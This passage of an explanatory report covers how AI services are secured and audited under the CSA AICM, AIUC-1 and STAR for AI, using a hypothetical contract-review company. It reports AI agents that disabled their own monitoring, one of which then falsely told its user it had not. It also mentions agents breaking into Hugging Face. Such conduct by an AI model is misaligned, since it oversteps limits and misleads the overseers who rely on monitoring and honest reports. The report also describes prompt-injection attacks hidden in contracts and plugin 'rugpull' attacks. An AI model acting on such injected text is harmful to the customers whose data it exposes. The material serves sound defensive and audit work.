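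| Afterwards | LOG-15, LOG-16 | Investigators find the instruction and what it caused | The harm has already happened |

The plugin's rule is the best protection for the customer's clauses because it depends on the destination, so rewording the instruction doesn't help the attacker. *Beyond Pattern Matching* similarly argues that the defences that last tend to use things an attacker can't easily change, such as where a text came from. For instance, the company could prevent text from the other party from ever triggering a message.

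The false rating is harder to prevent. The service has to be able to answer "low risk", so restricting its permissions can't block a false one. The service reviews each clause in a separate request, so hidden text beside clause 30 affects only the review of that clause. But the attacker could repeat the text beside every clause, and separate reviews can miss risks that appear only when the model reads two clauses together. As a simple backup, ordinary code could list every clause that mentions liability or damages for the lawyer to read, whatever the model's rating.

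### Keeping customers' data apart

Sensitive data can leak without an attacker, for example when a search returns another customer's clause. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (Rempe, 2025), which collects the Alliance's advice on common weaknesses, recommends checking permissions at retrieval. If each search runs with the permissions of the legal department that asked, the model never receives other customers' text and can't reveal it. Telling the model to keep a secret is much weaker protection, as the tests with planted secrets showed.

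AIS-14 requires protection for caches. If two customers upload the same standard form, a shared cache might give one of them an answer that mentions the other's negotiating position. The Cloud Security Alliance tells auditors to check that the cache keeps customers separate and to look for timing leaks, because an unusually fast reply can reveal that somebody else recently asked the same thing.

Permissions don't protect old contracts that the model memorised during fine-tuning, because the weights don't record which customer supplied which text. Fine-tuning a separate version for each customer would solve this but cost more.

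### Logging prompts without exposing them

Under LOG-15 and LOG-16, the contract-review company keeps another copy of every contract. It needs these copies to investigate the hidden instruction, but an intruder could steal them.

The Cloud Security Alliance's audit steps for model providers reflect the same conflict. Auditors check whether the logs capture prompts, but also whether they leave out proprietary information, unless the provider needs it to improve the model and protects it properly. Under LOG-16, they also check that providers use output logs to train safety filters or improve models. Using the logs this way could breach a promise not to train on customers' contracts, so the company should keep its promise and record why it departs from the guidance.

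The company can reduce the risk through redaction, replacing each name or account number with a code before writing to its everyday log. Investigators can still see when the same party appears twice. Redaction software finds phone numbers easily but may miss a sentence about a planned takeover. It can also remove evidence, such as the outside email address in a hidden instruction, which looks like any other email address. The company therefore still needs to keep the full text for a while, in the separate store it set up when it agreed its contracts with suppliers.

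LOG-04 limits access to that store and requires a record of everyone who reads it. Auditors check that engineers don't have permanent access to sensitive logs without approval.

Deletion limits how much an intruder can take. At 300 contracts a day, a 30-day store holds 9,000 contracts, while a one-year store would hold about 110,000. For LOG-02, auditors look for both secure disposal and, "where feasible", logs that nobody can alter. These aims conflict if a customer asks for early deletion. If the company encrypted each customer's entries with a separate key, it could destroy that customer's key and leave the rest of the log intact.

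After 30 days, the company can keep a short record of the time, account, model version and a hash of the uploaded file. If someone discovers a malicious contract three months later, the company can use the hash to find which other customers uploaded an identical copy.

### Plugins and agents

AIS-13 requires organisations to run AI tools and plugins in isolated environments, or sandboxes. A flaw in the plugin that saves marked-up contracts should not let an attacker reach the customer database. Auditors look for limits on memory and running time, checks on the values the model passes to a tool, and tests of whether a plugin can escape the sandbox. But a plugin that sends contracts needs an outside connection, and sandboxing does not determine whether a particular contract should be sent.

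Plugins can also change after the company has approved them. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), which covers a common standard for connecting models to tools, calls this a "rugpull" attack. Its countermeasures include pinning the plugin's version, controlling updates and watching for changes in behaviour. Pinning works for software the company runs itself, but a supplier can silently change a plugin on its own server, just as it can change a hosted model.

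For agents, AIS-11 requires only that an organisation establish security boundaries. The Alliance's guidelines for all parties recommend setting these boundaries by role, data sensitivity and environment, testing them, and placing decoys to catch agents that cross them. The only item specific to application providers recommends prompt filtering and rate limits in the user interface. A company could therefore cite its rate limit as a security boundary even if its plugin could email any file to anyone.

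*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) gives a fuller method for coding agents that have more authority than their tasks require. (CVE is the public catalogue of known software flaws, which doesn't list this kind of problem.) The contract-review company could adapt it as follows:

- list what the plugin can do in testing and in live use;
- remove any high-impact action it doesn't need, such as deleting files;
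- require a lawyer's approval before it sends anything;
- monitor both its actions and its settings;
- try the forbidden actions regularly to confirm that the system blocks them.

### AIUC-1's requirements for agents

AIUC-1 certifies specific deployed agents. Sigman (2026), in *What is AIUC-1?*, lists its six areas as data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. Before the final audit, testers probe the live system for prompt injection, data leaks and unsafe tool use. Sigman says the whole process typically takes four to eight weeks.

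Its requirements are more specific than AIS-11. LatticeFlow's copy of the January 2026 version includes a requirement to limit an agent's access and actions to those that fit its context and declared objectives. Another requirement, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls*, is that third parties test an agent's tool use at least every three months. The tests cover unauthorised actions, access to restricted information and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope.

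AIUC-1's testers try to get injected instructions past the defences, whereas AIS-15, which Bregkou lists among the controls AIUC-1 lacks, requires a particular kind of defence. The contract-review company could use the AICM to choose its safeguards and AIUC-1's tests to check whether the plugin stays within its limits. It is less clear that the certificate is worth the money. Sigman works for Schellman, an audit firm with an interest in demand for certification, and *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cautions that the scheme still has to earn credibility.

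Other frameworks also have gaps. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) scored 16 of them against 193 threats to agents. OWASP's list for agents scored highest, with at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats but direct and specific protection for only 28 of them (14.5%). NIST's AI RMF gave at least moderate guidance on 48.7%. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) attributes the gap partly to timing, since agents came into wide use in about 18 months and standards take years. It recommends adding AIUC-1, OWASP's work or the Alliance's separate Agentic Profile to any assessment of an agent against the EU AI Act or ISO 42001.

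### Agents that switched off their monitoring

An agent can exceed its authority even when nobody attacks it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases that OpenAI reported on 20 October. In one, on 3 October, an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching Slack history, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts.

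OpenAI discovered the other case on 6 October. An agent migrating a program removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user it hadn't. Both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

Input filters would have flagged nothing, because the instructions were routine. A boundary under AIS-11 would have helped only if it covered monitoring. The safest arrangement is to give the agent an account without permission to change monitoring, which IAM-05's limits on access support. LOG-14 also requires immediate notice when monitoring fails. A separate system could provide that notice by sending a harmless test event every few minutes and raising an alarm if no alert follows. Staff should rely on that system's result even if the agent reports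 something different.

Quarterly tests could easily miss an agent that occasionally disables monitoring. If it does so in one task out of 1,000, a test of 300 tasks has only a 26% chance of detecting it.

### Floods, outages and wrong answers

Denial of service is partly an ordinary network problem, which the cloud provider handles under I&S-09. AI services have an added difficulty because their requests vary widely in size. A limit of 60 requests a minute allows 30,000 tokens a minute if each request has 500, but 6 million if each has 100,000. The contract-review company should therefore limit tokens as well as requests.

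The service operator should also limit each customer's usage. All customers share the operator's quota at the model host, so a single account could use up everyone's capacity. A cap on total spending limits the bill, but an attacker who reaches the cap still stops the service, so it is better to slow the heaviest accounts first. Rempe also recommends blocking agents stuck in a loop and requiring approval for expensive actions.

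For model failure, MDS-11 requires an evaluation of how the model and its servers could fail, and measures to reduce the harm. The audit steps mostly concern redundancy. A spare server helps when the first one crashes, but a second copy of the same model will give much the same wrong answers. A different model might avoid those errors, but it needs its own tests, and if another company hosts it, that company also sees the contracts.

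The Alliance's continuity guidelines recommend that AI features keep responding or "degrade gracefully" during an outage. For this service, the worst response would be an empty list of risks, because a lawyer would take it to mean the contract was fine. The service should instead list the clauses it did not review.

Output checks under AIS-10 can catch some hallucinations. For example, code can check whether every clause the service quotes appears word for word in the contract. This catches invented clauses but does not detect bad judgements about real ones.

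For continuous monitoring under MDS-10, auditors look for a baseline and a threshold for each measure. The company doesn't know the right answers in live use, so it has to watch indirect signs, such as how often lawyers overrule the service or how many contracts have no flagged clauses. If 5% of contracts normally have none, that is an average of 15 out of 300 a day. Most days would have between about 7 and 23 because of random variation, so the company should investigate if there are 40. A single contract with a hidden instruction would not show up in these figures.

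### Six stages for a service that changes daily

In one afternoon, the contract-review company might edit the system prompt, add a standard clause to the retrieval store and give the plugin a new permission. The six stages can still describe each change if the company treats them as overlapping kinds of work. If it treats them as a fixed sequence, it will evaluate the service only once, before launch, and the results won't cover these changes.

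The AICM usually calls for review at least annually or after significant changes, but the company has to decide which changes are significant. A spreadsheet column listing the events that trigger each control would help. An edited system prompt could trigger the prompt-injection tests and the weekly set of risky clauses, and a new plugin permission could trigger an attempt at every forbidden action. A new standard clause may need only a second person's approval. AIS-05 supports this approach by requiring acceptance criteria for upgrades and new versions, with automated tests where possible.

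AIUC-1's three-month interval has the same weakness. A company that releases an update every working day puts out about 65 versions between tests.

An agent's behaviour can change without a new release. Sigman notes that it can shift with the agent's context, the tools available to it and the responses it gets from other systems. Testing before deployment can't cover every combination of these, so the company has to rely on permissions set outside the model and on monitoring that the agent can't switch off.

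## Auditing whether a control works

Auditors distinguish a control's design from its operating effectiveness. Suppose the contract-review company requires two engineers to approve every new plugin permission. The design is sound, but if one engineer approved all 40 of last year's changes alone, the control did not operate. A control can also operate consistently but be poorly designed, such as a filter that runs on every upload for a year but looks only for database commands.

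An auditor can often judge a control's design from documents and one worked example, but needs records from the whole period under review, usually several months, to judge how the control operated. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts the information auditors use into structural (policies, organisation charts), procedural (control designs, system documentation), operational (staff interviews, incident records, internal test results) and technical (logs, monitoring systems, code). Policies and control designs mostly describe what should happen, so an auditor who receives nothing else can report on the design but has little basis for saying that the control worked.

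### The procedure

The AICM's Audit and Assurance domain requires a company to set audit policies (A&A-01), have an independent assessment every year (A&A-02), arrange extra assessments after significant changes or when new risks emerge (A&A-03), check its compliance with relevant laws and contracts (A&A-04), manage audits from planning to final report (A&A-05), and plan how to fix the problems auditors find (A&A-06).

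For the test of a single control, the Cloud Security Alliance gives separate steps. The most detailed, such as those for plugin sandboxes (AIS-13), go from interviews to a full list of items, then to evidence and evaluation. Together with the A&A controls, they suggest this order:

1. Agree the scope: the systems, the period and the criteria for passing.
2. Interview the person who runs the control.
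3. Obtain the population, meaning every item the control should have covered.
4. Compare the population with records from another source to see whether it is complete.
5. Draw a sample.
6. Inspect the evidence for each item in the sample.
7. Repeat the company's own test where possible.
8. Grade the finding.
9. Return later to check the repair.

An audit's scope needs a claim that evidence can contradict. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) describes an audit as evaluating evidence against a specified claim, a scope and criteria. An auditor can test the claim that "every model released since January had a recorded checksum before it went live", but "the service is secure" is too vague to test.

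Interviews help an auditor understand a control, but they are weak evidence that it works. *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (Journal of Accountancy, February 2026) warned that examiners in rushed audits may rely too heavily on interviews and take the client's word.

### AIS-04 and the models nobody listed

AIS-04 requires a secure process for developing software, from requirements to operation. The Cloud Security Alliance instructs auditors of model providers to interview development leaders and read the policies, then obtain an inventory of every model the provider developed or modified during the audit period. The auditors compare this inventory with training logs, code repositories and deployment pipelines.

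Suppose the auditor is examining the contract-review company's model host. The host's registry lists 212 models for the year, but its training logs show 219 jobs that saved a model. Five of the extra seven were experiments that engineers deleted. The deployment pipeline shows that the other two served customers for several weeks.

A sample from the registry could not have included those two models, which are the most likely to have skipped the security tests. The auditor should examine both in full and find out how an engineer could deploy an unregistered model. A model trained outside the usual systems might also be missing from the training logs. The cloud provider's bills for processors are also a useful check, because the host's engineers can't edit them.

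For each model in the sample, the auditor looks for adversarial tests, a privacy evaluation and a bias assessment, all dated before its release. A red-team report dated three days after the release would satisfy a checklist that only requires a report, but it shows that the control failed for that model. The auditor also looks at threat models, scan results and repair tickets. If a scan found 30 vulnerabilities and nobody opened a ticket, the repair process is failing even though the scanning works.

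### MDS-08 on invented records

The contract-review company has so few models that its auditor can test them all. Suppose it released six fine-tuned versions in the first half of 2026. The engineer in charge explains that when a manager approves a version, the release script gets a checksum from the model host, records it, and checks that it still matches when the version goes live. The company also runs the same check on all stored versions every December.

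The auditor checks the list of releases against the host's invoices, which show six fine-tuning jobs. In July, the auditor has the host recalculate each checksum from the stored file. If the host only looked up the old value in its database, it would report a match even if the file had changed.

| Version | Approved and released | Recorded checksum | Checksum in July | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
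| 1 | 9 January | 4e1a… | 4e1a… | Match |
| 2 | 6 February | 93c7… | 93c7… | Match |
| 3 | 6 March | None | b05d… | No comparison possible |
| 4 | 10 April | 71f2… | 71f2… | Match |
| 5 | 8 May | c8e6… | 2ad9… | Mismatch |
| 6 | 5 June | 0b3f… | 0b3f… | Match |

According to the release log, the host didn't respond to the request for version 3's checksum, and the script continued without one. The July checksum can't fill the gap because it describes the file as it was in July, but a backup from March might fill it.

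For version 5, the host's log shows that an engineer replaced the file on 19 May to correct a setting that cut some answers short. Nobody approved the replacement, which stayed in use for 17 days and reviewed about 5,100 contracts, at 300 a day.

Version 3 is mainly a failure of operation, since the company skipped a step that its own procedure required. Version 5 shows a gap in the design, because the script worked as intended but nothing would have compared the file again until December. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* include a check that the company verifies integrity "after any model update or change", so the December comparison alone was not enough.

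The auditor could write the finding like this:

> This finding on MDS-08, Model Integrity Checks, is graded high. The auditor tested all six versions released between 1 January and 30 June 2026, and four matched their recorded checksums. Version 3 had no recorded checksum because the release script continued after the host failed to respond, so the auditor could not determine whether anyone changed it after approval. Version 5 did not match the approved file because an engineer had replaced it on 19 May without approval, and the company did not notice. The replacement reviewed about 5,100 contracts before version 6 took over on 5 June. The auditor saw no sign of malice, but an intruder with the same access could have changed the model just as easily. The company should block any release without a checksum, compare the file in use every day and require a second person to approve replacements.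 It should also test the replaced version 5 and decide whether any contracts need another review. The head of engineering is responsible for completing this by 31 August 2026.

The grade has to reflect what an attacker could do with the same gap, as well as what the engineer did. The company might object because the engineer was fixing a fault. The missing checksum alone would probably deserve a medium grade.

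The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) introduces a maturity model for scoring how well an organisation manages its controls. Auditors still need to grade each finding, because a company with mature procedures can have a serious vulnerability.

Under A&A-06, auditors check that the repair plan addresses the finding, that someone accountable approved it and that the company retested the model. The auditor can test the new design in a morning by altering a file in a test environment and waiting for the alarm. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends this kind of live test under CCC-07, which covers detecting unexpected changes. Auditors "create model artifact inconsistencies" and check whether the monitoring detects them. Operating effectiveness takes longer to establish. After three months, the auditor can review the log of about 90 daily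 comparisons, especially those on holidays and on days when the host was unavailable.

### What 25 clean items show

Larger populations require sampling. Suppose the model host made 20,000 changes during the year. The auditor picks 25 at random and finds that all had the required approval.

If a proportion *p* of all changes lacked approval, the chance that all 25 sampled changes were approved would be (1 − *p*)²⁵. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or 11.3%. So at 95% confidence, the clean sample is compatible with about 11% of all changes, or more than 2,000, lacking approval.

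| Items checked, with no failures | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | Just under 0.1% |

Dividing three by the number of items gives nearly the same answers. One failure among the 25 would raise the limit to about 18%.

The last row comes from *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text that uses the same formula and sets out its conditions. The items have to be independent, so 25 approvals that one manager signed in a single afternoon don't qualify. The auditor also has to fix the sample size beforehand, and can't keep adding items until the result looks good. The result means that a host with a failure rate above 11.3% would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% chance of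 being below 11.3%.

The formula overstates the possible failure rate when the population is small. If the host had made only 40 changes and the auditor checked 25 of them and found no failures, the 95% limit would be two failures among the 40, or 5%.

The Cloud Security Alliance asks for a "representative sample" under AIS-04 but doesn't suggest a size. It tells auditors to include major changes and emergency releases when they check quality testing under CCC-02. This makes sense because people in a hurry are more likely to skip a step, but a hand-picked sample can't be used to estimate how well the control works for other changes. The auditor should examine the emergency releases separately, draw a random sample from the rest and report the two results separately.

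### When someone is looking for the weak case

People miss approvals because of haste, holidays or confusion, so the failures in a random sample should resemble those outside it. The same may not be true of attacks, because an attacker deliberately looks for the one input that gets through.

Suppose the contract-review company's filter blocks 999 of every 1,000 hostile inputs. A test of 25 random hostile inputs has a 97.5% chance of finding nothing wrong. An attacker can keep trying, and can use each blocked attempt to guide the next.

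A red team searches for weak cases as an attacker would. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) points out that a single failure in such tests proves that a system isn't robust, but passing a set of targeted tests doesn't prove that it is. Because testers seek out difficult cases, their results also can't be used to estimate how often the system fails in normal use.

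The paper proposes testing two opposing hypotheses: that the system has no failures, and that the auditor's search will eventually find one. An auditor would need evidence against the second hypothesis before passing the system, because finding no failures may only mean that the search was too short.

A red-team report should describe the effort as well as the result, for example, "Two testers made 1,200 attempts over 40 hours, without seeing the filter's rules, and none succeeded." If the report includes only "The filter passed," readers can't tell whether the testers did more than spend an afternoon trying a list of old attacks.

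The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors test controls both directly and indirectly. Under AIS-15, auditors of model providers themselves try to break the separation between instructions and data, for example by imitating the markers around a document. Under AIS-09, they check that the provider runs red-team exercises and improves its filters afterwards. Sampling is useful again for this second check, because repairs leave tickets that auditors can count and inspect.

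### What the auditor gets to see

Auditors have black-box access when they can only query a system, and white-box access when they can also inspect the model's weights and internal calculations. Outside-the-box access covers code, documents, data and internal test results. For most AICM controls, outside-the-box access matters more than the other two. For example, an auditor checking MDS-08 needs logs and checksums and would learn nothing from the model's internal calculations.

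Whether more access is the best way to improve an audit depends on the audit's task. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulated audits while varying the auditor's access, number of queries and computing power. Queries and computing power mattered more than access for estimating how differently a model treated two groups, but access was decisive for detecting a developer that passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another.

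Both experiments used small classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, so they don't show how much access an audit of a commercial service needs. The second result still gives auditors reason to be wary of letting a company collect the evidence for them. An auditor without access to the model's internals can at least send requests from an ordinary customer account and save the answers.

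Goyal and colleagues also describe how little access outsiders had after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They had to keep to seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

*Access Denied* (2025), which reviews earlier work on algorithm audits, notes that outside auditors typically struggle to get the information they need. The right to audit in the contract-review company's agreement (STA-11) should therefore specify which logs, files and staff its auditor can access.

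*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of the most advanced AI developers. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company gives them. At the highest, they could rule out significant deception by the company. The paper describes the first level as the peak of current practice and the top two as not yet feasible. Some of its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they stand to benefit from more auditing. Even so, any audit report would be more useful if it stated which evidence the auditor had collected and which the company had supplied.

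Audit conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that some can become misleading within days or weeks, and recommend stating the conditions under which a conclusion no longer holds. Gomez and colleagues expect conclusions about a model's behaviour to become outdated fastest and those about governance slowest.

### Auditors on their own trade

In 2026, several auditors told the Journal of Accountancy that software vendors who promise fast, cheap reports pressure accounting firms to cut corners. Terry O'Brien of the audit firm Schellman described comparing five reports from the same source and finding them identical apart from the client's logo. The auditors' accounts mostly concern SOC 2 reports, but the same problems could easily affect audits against the AICM.

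In May 2026, the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body, told the reviewers who check accounting firms' work to look for audits that repeat the same work for different clients. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, reading a single audit file is often not enough. Where reviewers see signs of trouble, they may compare about five audits by different partners and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. If a firm has not adapted its work to each client's risks, the audits don't conform to professional standards.

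The most serious allegations concern Delve, a compliance platform. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports a whistleblower's claims that audit conclusions existed before the observation periods ended, and that controls passed despite missing evidence on access reviews, logging and incident tests. Delve denies the claims, saying that it supplies standard templates and that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions.

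If the allegations are true, nobody could have tested operating effectiveness, because the period in question had not ended. Coalfire's *Fraudulent GRC Allegations* describes the more ordinary problem of reports that weren't fabricated but weren't "meaningfully tested either". KPMG's *Beyond compliance* (2025) adds that an auditor with a checklist mentality may overlook a change such as the introduction of AI.

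Coalfire, KPMG and Schellman all sell audits and lose business to cheaper competitors, and none gives a figure for how common bad reports are. The AICPA's instructions are better evidence that the problem is real, because they create work for its own members. Auditors also have little experience with AI. Kavin Anburaj, an internal audit director at Meta, called AI audits "a new muscle" in remarks published by AICPA & CIMA.

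### Faults in the Alliance's audit guides

Many of the Cloud Security Alliance's steps for auditing model providers involve checking whether a document exists. For UEM-06, which requires devices to lock automatically, three of the five steps concern the written policy. An auditor would learn more by leaving ten laptops idle for 15 minutes and checking whether they lock.

MDS-08 has the same weakness, because none of its seven steps has the auditor calculate a checksum. The steps cover the documented process, the choice of algorithm, the security of the stored checksums, the procedures for comparing them, how the provider shares them, whether every version has a checksum and whether checks follow a transfer. An auditor who followed them literally at the contract-review company would discover that version 3 had no checksum but could easily miss that version 5 had been replaced, because it had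 a checksum on record.

MDS-08 also allows a long interval between checks, since it requires only one a year. If someone alters a file at a random time, a yearly check will take six months on average to reveal it, compared with half a day for a daily check. Checking daily requires almost no resources.

The control also takes account of risk and whether the file has changed hands, and the signature checks in MDS-09 should expose an altered file much sooner, unless whoever altered it could also sign it. An auditor should assess the two controls together, because a yearly checksum may be acceptable where the signature checks work but is a poor safeguard by itself.

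Other faults look like editing mistakes:

- The steps for MDS-13, on safe file formats, are for orchestrated service providers, although they appear in the guide for model providers.
- The first step for SEF-02, on handling incidents promptly, has the auditor check the application provider's policies.
- TVM-08 concerns the schedule for repairing vulnerabilities, but its steps describe detecting them. Two steps about repair schedules appear under TVM-03, which is about detection.
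- In the guide for application providers, the steps for MDS-03, on model documentation, are a copy of the six steps for checking signatures under MDS-09. An auditor who followed them would check the signatures twice and never open the model card.

The Cloud Security Alliance invited public comments on a draft until September 2025, and its *AICM Auditing Guidelines* (2025) asked reviewers to check for consistency across roles. Either the reviewers missed these mistakes or someone introduced them later.

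The Alliance has a reasonable reply to much of this criticism. It described the draft steps as "not exhaustive or prescriptive", and the June 2026 guide for model providers tells auditors to "apply professional judgment" and adapt the procedures. A competent auditor would notice that MDS-13 has the wrong steps, write better ones and recalculate the checksums without being told to.

This reply is weaker for auditors who are short of time or new to AI, because they depend most on the written steps. Relying on judgement also makes reports harder to compare. One auditor might recalculate every checksum and another might only read the policy, yet both could record that MDS-08 passed. The Alliance could quickly fix the misplaced text, and could add one recalculation to the MDS-08 steps. Until it does, auditors should list the tests they performed for each control, with the population size, the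 sample size and how they chose the sample.

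## Publishing an assessment and judging someone else's

The contract-review company's audit report is useful to a legal department only if the department can read it. STAR for AI, the Alliance's assurance programme, has a public registry where providers post assessments of their services, so buyers can read them before signing. At every level of the programme, the provider fills in the AI-CAIQ, a questionnaire about the AICM. Colby (2026), in *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, counts 320 questions on the 247 controls in version 1.1.

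### Filling in the AI-CAIQ

A useful response has four parts: an answer, the owner of the control, a description of what the provider does, and evidence.

Providers usually answer yes or no for each control. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) allows a "yes" for a control with minor gaps if the provider documents them with a repair plan and target dates. This makes it easier to admit small faults, which a provider might hide if one missing checksum meant answering "no". But the provider decides which gaps are minor, so a buyer who only counts "yes" answers can't tell a complete control from one that still needs work.

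The provider names one of the five roles as the control's owner or explains how several parties share the control. The description should cover how the control works in this particular service, including how often it runs and who acts on the results. Evidence can be a policy, a risk assessment, model documentation or a log. The contract-review company can name its logs without publishing them and offer to show them to serious buyers under a confidentiality agreement.

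At 20 minutes a question, the questionnaire takes about 107 hours, or nearly three working weeks. A 20-person company will be tempted to copy answers from old sales questionnaires, which may describe an earlier version of the product. It is better for the engineer who runs a control to describe it and for a colleague to check the description against recent records.

### Who checks what

| Listing | Outside check | Does an outsider test the AICM controls? |
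|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessment | None | No |
| Level 1, Valid-AI-ted | Software scores the written answers | No |
| Level 2 as launched in November 2025 | Software scores the answers; a certification body audits the AI management system against ISO 42001 | Not required |
| Level 2 certification, late 2026 | Software scores the answers; a certification body audits against ISO 27001, ISO 42001 or both, plus the AICM | Yes |
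| Level 2 attestation, late 2026 | Software scores the answers; an accounting firm extends its SOC 2 examination to the AICM | Yes |

Valid-AI-ted is the Cloud Security Alliance's AI-based scoring service. It was first used for the older cloud questionnaire, where the Alliance admitted that the quality of providers' answers varied widely. For AI services, it scores providers' AI-CAIQ answers for completeness, clarity and governance maturity, using the AICM's implementation and auditing guidelines. A provider that passes gets a badge on its listing.

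The Alliance also said that a pass on the cloud version shows that the provider did the self-assessment with care and "achieved a robust security baseline". Software that reads only the answers can give some evidence of care, but it can't establish the security baseline. Before its audit, the contract-review company could have described its release script clearly, completely and honestly, and passed, even though version 5 of its model was running with a file that nobody had approved.

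Buyers also don't see how easily a provider passed. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing*, the detailed scores go privately to the provider, which can revise its answers and resubmit them up to ten times, or without limit if it is an Alliance member. Resubmission is useful when the provider fixes a control in between, but the provider may have only reworded its answers. If scores vary between runs, a provider could also pass by chance. A weak questionnaire with a 10% chance of passing each time would have a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts.

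### How Level 2 changed

The Alliance opened Level 1 in October 2025 and Level 2 on 20 November. Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Microsoft and Zendesk as the first Level 2 holders. Each needed an ISO 42001 certificate from an accredited body, a completed AI-CAIQ and a passing score from Valid-AI-ted.

None of this required anyone outside the provider to test the AICM controls. The certification body audited the management system, the provider answered the questions about the controls, and software scored the answers. The ISO auditor may have examined some of the same safeguards, because the standard overlaps with the AICM, but did not have to check the AI-CAIQ answers.

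Microsoft's own account is consistent with this. *Microsoft leads the way earning CSA STAR for AI 42001* (Om_Vaiti, 2025) describes an ISO 42001 certificate, published questionnaires and the Alliance's recognition that they met its quality benchmarks. The post does not mention an audit against the AICM.

The Alliance's explanatory article called this an "initial version" of the Level 2 "designation", which was fair. Its press release used the stronger word "certification" and quoted Zendesk's security chief, who said Level 2 gave customers "independently validated assurance" of how Zendesk manages AI. An independent body had certified the management system, but its certification did not cover Zendesk's answers about individual controls.

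In March 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance published *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification*, which covers assessing the AICM as part of an ISO 27001 or ISO 42001 audit. The Alliance relaunched Level 2 in November. *Cloud Security Alliance launches verified AI assurance level* (Catugal, 2026) describes three certification routes, which combine the AICM with ISO 27001, ISO 42001 or both, and a separate attestation route for companies with a SOC 2 programme.

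The Cloud Security Alliance's *Get Listed or Manage Your Listing* requires the provider to hire an accredited certification body or assessment firm to extend its existing audit to the AICM. Every route also requires an AI-CAIQ that has passed Valid-AI-ted. For certification, the auditor has to submit the result to the registry, according to the Alliance's *STAR for AI Level 2 Certification* (2026). This makes it harder for a provider to post a certificate that its auditor never issued.

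SOC 2 is probably the most informative option for a buyer who wants to know whether controls worked over several months. Catugal reports that it covers both the design and operating effectiveness of controls. The buyer should ask for a Type 2 report, which covers a period and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions, because a Type 1 report covers only the design on a particular date. An ISO certificate is much shorter, so the buyer has to ask for the audit report behind it.

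"Level 2" therefore has two meanings, and outdated explanations still circulate. In August 2026, Colby, of the audit firm Linford & Co, wrote that Level 2 was available only to companies with an ISO 42001 certificate. Colby also called it a third-party assessment but did not explain that the outside audit covered the management system, not the AICM controls.

Few companies held Level 2 in its first months. BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification* reports that Andesite AI became the third holder on 28 January 2026. That count predates the relaunch, so a buyer should search the registry for current holders. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don’t Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) cites over 3,400 assessments, but that figure covers the whole registry, including ordinary cloud services.

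Security Boulevard also points out that companies selling security tools for AI agents were conspicuously absent from STAR for AI. The programme is voluntary and new, so a missing listing doesn't mean a product is unsafe. A buyer can ask an unlisted company to complete an AI-CAIQ privately.

### Reading a listing

A legal department that is considering an AI service can read its listing in this order:

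1. Confirm that the listing covers the service it intends to buy.
2. Look at the components under the level, to see which outside checks took place.
3. Check the version and date of each component.
4. Read every "no" and every answer marked not applicable.
5. Copy out the duties left to the customer and give each one an owner.
6. Read the descriptions of the most important controls and mark the vague ones.
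7. Ask the provider about the gaps and request the relevant audit reports.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Microsoft 365* covers email, file storage, Teams and Microsoft 365 Copilot, among other products, so a buyer of Copilot has to find out whether an answer about input checks describes Copilot or Microsoft's email filters.

A certificate can also cover less than the listing's title suggests. StackPosture, a website that tracks vendors' certificates, reported in June 2026 that Zendesk's ISO 42001 certificate covered only Automations & Intelligence, Zendesk LMS, Zendesk QA and Workforce Management. A buyer of another Zendesk product should ask for the certificate's scope statement.

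Microsoft's AI-CAIQ is version 1.0.2, dated 18 November 2025. About a year later, the registry marked it "Deprecated" because Microsoft had not updated it within its validity period. The Alliance says this does not necessarily mean non-compliance and suggests asking the company for an update. The Level 2 entry that depended on this questionnaire was still on the page, without a date or a warning of its own, so a buyer who looked only at the highest level would have missed the deprecation.

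The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Zendesk* has an AI-CAIQ with the same version and date, so it was due to lapse at about the same time unless Zendesk renewed it. Both questionnaires predate AICM 1.1, so they can't cover the controls it added.

Intercom, another maker of customer-service software, has a more recent questionnaire but a lower level. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Intercom, Inc* shows a version 1.1.0 AI-CAIQ from July 2026 but no Valid-AI-ted badge. It also shows an ISO 42001 certificate and an AIUC-1 certificate, which involves quarterly red teaming. Under the original rules, Intercom needed only a pass from Valid-AI-ted to reach Level 2. Outside testing of the system that AIUC-1 covers may already have been more thorough than the original Level 2 required.

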